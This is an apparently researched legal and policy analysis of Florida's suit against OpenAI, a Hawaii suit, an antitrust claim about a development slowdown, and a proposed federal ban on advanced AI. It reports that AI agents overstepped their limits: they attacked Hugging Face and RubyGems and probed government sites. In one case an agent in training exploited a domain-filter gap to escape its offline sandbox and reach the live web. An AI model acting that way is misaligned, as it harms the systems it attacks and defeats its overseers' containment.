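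In June he asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and orders about children's data and misleading safety claims. None of his requests expressly limited the development of new models. The closest was a general request to bar the "acts and practices" that break Florida's consumer-protection and nuisance laws, and the acts he described were mostly ways of designing and selling ChatGPT. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by a privacy group that supports the suit, lists no limit on development either.

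OpenAI then tried to move the case to federal court. Florida called the company's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). Dickerson reported in mid-September that a federal judge had sent the case back (*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Uthmeier had prepared for this dispute by disclaiming any federal claim in his complaint and citing the federal law on children's online privacy only as evidence of public policy.

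### The September motion

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary one. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) has the most detailed list of its terms. The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards, or misrepresenting how safe, reliable or accurate ChatGPT is. OpenAI would also have to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Florida also objects to the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and wants OpenAI to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

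Reporters use different terms for the condition on new models, and the terms imply very different powers for outsiders. Stan refers to independent guardrails, and Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* refers to third-party ones. *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) refers to third-party oversight, while the headline of Downing (2026), *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI models*, uses "third-party approval". If a guardrail is enough, OpenAI could buy monitoring software from another company and carry on. Oversight might require OpenAI to let outsiders watch, while approval would let an outsider stop a training run.

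The difference between third-party oversight and third-party approval matters because OpenAI could plausibly argue that its November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire already provide oversight. They would not provide approval, because the assessors' published role is to examine models and report on them, not to decide whether OpenAI may train them. A judge who granted the motion would need to name the third party, or at least say who chooses it and what it must certify.

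As Stan describes it, Florida's limit applies to all new models, not just more capable ones. The court wouldn't have to measure capability, but the limit would also cover a new model that is weaker or safer than the old one. It could also conflict with Florida's other requests. Developers usually change how a chatbot talks by training it further, so OpenAI might need a new model to make ChatGPT sound less human. Written instructions to the existing model might achieve some of this, but the order should expressly allow training done to comply with it.

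OpenAI can also object that Florida wants more before trial than it requested in the complaint. The June complaint mainly described people harmed by a chatbot, but much of the evidence in the September motion concerns agents that broke into Hugging Face, attacked the RubyGems coding service, tried to hack US government websites and entered an Australian health-statistics portal. Florida could amend its complaint to cover these incidents, but would still have to connect them to Florida consumers or to a nuisance in the state.

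Uthmeier also cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that the incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The number is therefore better evidence that OpenAI has trouble controlling its agents than that they have done widespread damage.

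In the motion, Florida claims that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed the injunction: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This refers to Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But Altman's call for a general slowdown doesn't imply that he thinks OpenAI should stop while Google and Anthropic continue. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made that distinction in his reply, offering to work on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The objection applies less to the San Francisco nonprofits' lawsuit, which is against five developers.

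Florida has two procedural advantages over them. Its consumer-protection law expressly lets the attorney general seek an injunction, and a Florida judge may excuse the state from posting a bond. Eight states brought another suit in October 2026. Public plaintiffs like these generally don't have to show that they lost their own money, unlike private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law.

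The Florida judge had not ruled by mid-November, and no ruling was publicly known by early December.

### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI announced on Friday 25 September that it had paused training its most capable models, and Florida filed its motion the following Monday. Wheatley quotes OpenAI spokesperson Pusateri's response to the motion: "On Friday, we announced we've paused training our most capable models". Bot Mutiny, relaying a Reuters report in November, placed the pause after the filing, probably because Pusateri made this statement then.

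According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in training was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live one. It found a gap in the domain name filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS dates this to 20 September. A later Reuters report gives 2 September, which may be an error for the 20th.

OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) The pause was broader in one way than the limit the nonprofits want, because it covered tests and some internal use of existing models. Customers could still use released models. OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses,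 before resuming.

The announcement also came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the pause as the company's second in three months and dates the first to July, after the Hugging Face attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI attributed the earlier slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack in OpenAI's safety policy. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the same day that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

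OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, six days after announcing its September pause, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report on KSL. It had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training. It did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had no reliable way of knowing that the pause was over.

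The timing resolves the apparent conflict with OpenAI's November releases. Wheatley reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed in November, after OpenAI had been able to train again for at least a month. The version number suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the cancelled model, but it isn't evidence of how much training the two models shared.

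OpenAI had ended its own pause six weeks before the nonprofits sued on 12 November, so a judge should not reduce the bond on the ground that it had already stopped and had little to lose from an injunction. The companies can still point out that OpenAI found a problem and stopped without a court order. But the pause helps the nonprofits more, because OpenAI alone decided when its conditions were met, and on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

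### The attempt to stop ChatGPT in Hawaii

In 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident who works on philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, asked a federal court for a temporary restraining order against OpenAI. The order would have kept ChatGPT and the company's other products out of Hawaii until OpenAI adopted specified safety measures. His claims, which he explains in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, are defective design, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance. They overlap heavily with Florida's claims.

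Hunt's conditions came mostly from what he described as OpenAI's own commitments. He wanted the company to devote 20% of its resources to safety research, follow its published plan for artificial general intelligence, restore independent oversight and prevent people from using its models to manipulate elections. He also wanted protection for Hawaii's culture and natural resources. Basing conditions on a company's own commitments is sensible because it is awkward for the company to call a safeguard unreasonable after promising it.

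Even the most precise of them is ambiguous. OpenAI pledged in 2023 that research on controlling superintelligence would get, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Hunt refers to 20% of resources, which could mean the company's current total. If OpenAI's computing power had grown twentyfold since the pledge, the original promise would be only 1% of today's total. A judge would have to specify which total counts, and defining "meaningful oversight" would take much more work.

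A temporary restraining order was also poorly suited to these conditions, and a preliminary injunction would have been better. Rebuilding a company's governance could take months, but in federal court a restraining order issued without notice to the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

No court order has removed ChatGPT from Hawaii. OpenAI first responded that AI regulation is a "political question" for Congress and the president. The companies in San Francisco will probably make a similar argument, though they would have to rely on California's cases about complex policy instead of the federal doctrine.

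Like an order covering only Californian customers, Hunt's would have avoided most disputes over work done elsewhere but left training and internal tests untouched.

### The suit over an alleged agreement to slow down

Four of the nonprofits' five targets also face a lawsuit that makes the opposite complaint. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could have harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). AP does not name Meta, the fifth target. The theory is that if rivals agree not to improve their products, customers pay the same and get less.

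Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to stop training because its agents have escaped does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals stop the same week. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs bringing a conspiracy claim must allege facts suggesting that the companies actually agreed, not just that they behaved similarly. OpenAI's August slowdown is weak evidence of an agreement, because the Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra are enough to explain it.

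The companies could not easily defend a real agreement by saying that it made AI safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss prices with a customer until the customer had chosen one of them. They argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law does not allow a defence that "competition itself is unreasonable". Defending an agreement to stop improving AI models on the grounds that competition makes them dangerous looks similar. Companies have more freedom to agree on a technical safety standard, especially if anyone can meet it and still compete.

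A 1969 case is even closer in its facts. The US government accused American car manufacturers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled without admitting it. Unlike that alleged agreement, an agreement to pause frontier AI might protect the public. The difference would matter a great deal in a policy debate, but after the engineers' case it may not make a pause agreement legal under antitrust law.

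A court order involves no agreement between the companies, so it doesn't raise the antitrust problem, and the companies may request such an order together. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors can jointly lobby the government for a law that restricts competition, and later decisions extended this protection to genuine requests to courts. Altman could therefore have accepted Uthmeier's invitation to "join our ask to the court" without breaking antitrust law.

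A settlement would carry more antitrust risk, because if the five companies ended the San Francisco case by accepting a common capability limit, they would be agreeing to restrain competition among themselves. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that a drug company can violate antitrust law by paying rivals to settle patent cases and delay cheaper versions of its medicine. A judge's approval might help the AI companies, but they would be safer if each negotiated separately or the judge imposed the limit after a contested hearing. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so the companies could be less willing to settle.

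### The Sanders and Casar bill and the White House accord

Congress could impose a limit on every developer in the country without these difficulties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

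Under the list of traits, a regulator would check whether a model can do certain things, rather than whether it does them better than a model from November 2026, as the nonprofits propose. This avoids freezing the companies' ranking, and it could apply to a developer that had no frontier model on the filing date. But the choice of traits is critical because current models may already have some of them, an objection Reason raises in its headline. The nonprofits' capability limit cannot ban today's best models because it is defined by what those models can do.

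The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be similar to the one on autonomous research that the nonprofits requested. If Congress passed it, the nonprofits would have the specific prohibition their case now lacks, though they would still need the right to enforce it. Sanders kept pressing for the broader version in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

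The White House accord of 29 September is much weaker. It calls for outside safety checks but has no means of enforcing them, and it does not require anyone to stop training. Condon reports that days earlier President Trump had told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Government encouragement does not exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that oil companies gained no immunity merely because officials had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it. The accord is unlikely to violate antitrust law, because paying for a safety check does not stop a company from competing. Signatories would face a much greater antitrust risk if they used it to agree on a common release date or a limit on capability.

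### How development could resume

| Who asks | What would be barred | What would lift the bar | Who would check | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | Systems above the filing-date baseline, and autonomous AI research | No condition reported | No monitor reported; the court would have to arrange one | No ruling known |
| Florida | New OpenAI models | Independent guardrails | A third party, not named in press accounts | No ruling known |
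| Tamlyn Hunt | OpenAI products in Hawaii | Safety measures, most of them based on OpenAI's own commitments | The court | No order in force |
| OpenAI, for itself in September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A fix for the internet gap, and more red-teaming | OpenAI | Lifted on 1 October |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits, with a pause on advanced development | At the latest, a new act of Congress | Probably the proposed department | Not law |
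| White House accord | Nothing | Not applicable | Outside evaluators that companies commission | Signed by OpenAI and Anthropic |

The nonprofits' request appears to set no conditions for the companies to resume. EconoTimes, which describes the request in the most detail, mentions neither a safety test nor an end date. The companies could still ask the judge to change or lift the injunction under California's general rules, but the order would not specify what they had to prove. Under Florida's proposal, OpenAI would know from the start roughly what it had to produce.

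The nonprofits have a reasonable argument for leaving a condition out. They argue that nobody knows how to control much stronger systems, and a condition would require them to say what proof of control would be enough. If they chose a weak test, the companies could pass it quickly and claim that a court had declared their models safe. If the test were strict but badly designed, a company might spend its money on passing it instead of making its models safer.

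But an order without a condition is harder to justify as no broader than necessary. A company that developed excellent containment would face the same ban as one that did nothing, at least until it persuaded the judge to change the order. It would have less reason to invest in containment than under Florida's proposal, where that investment might let it build its next model. Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, describes the proposal as a temporary stop until additional safety measures are in place. A judge could more easily present such a stop as a way to prevent harm than as a decision about how far AI should go.

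OpenAI's September pause shows that a condition may achieve little if the company decides for itself when it has met it. The pause lasted six days, which may have been enough to close one gap in a filter but was not enough to find the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research reported three weeks after training resumed. The nonprofits could avoid this weakness by leaving the decision to independent testers whom the companies could not choose or dismiss.
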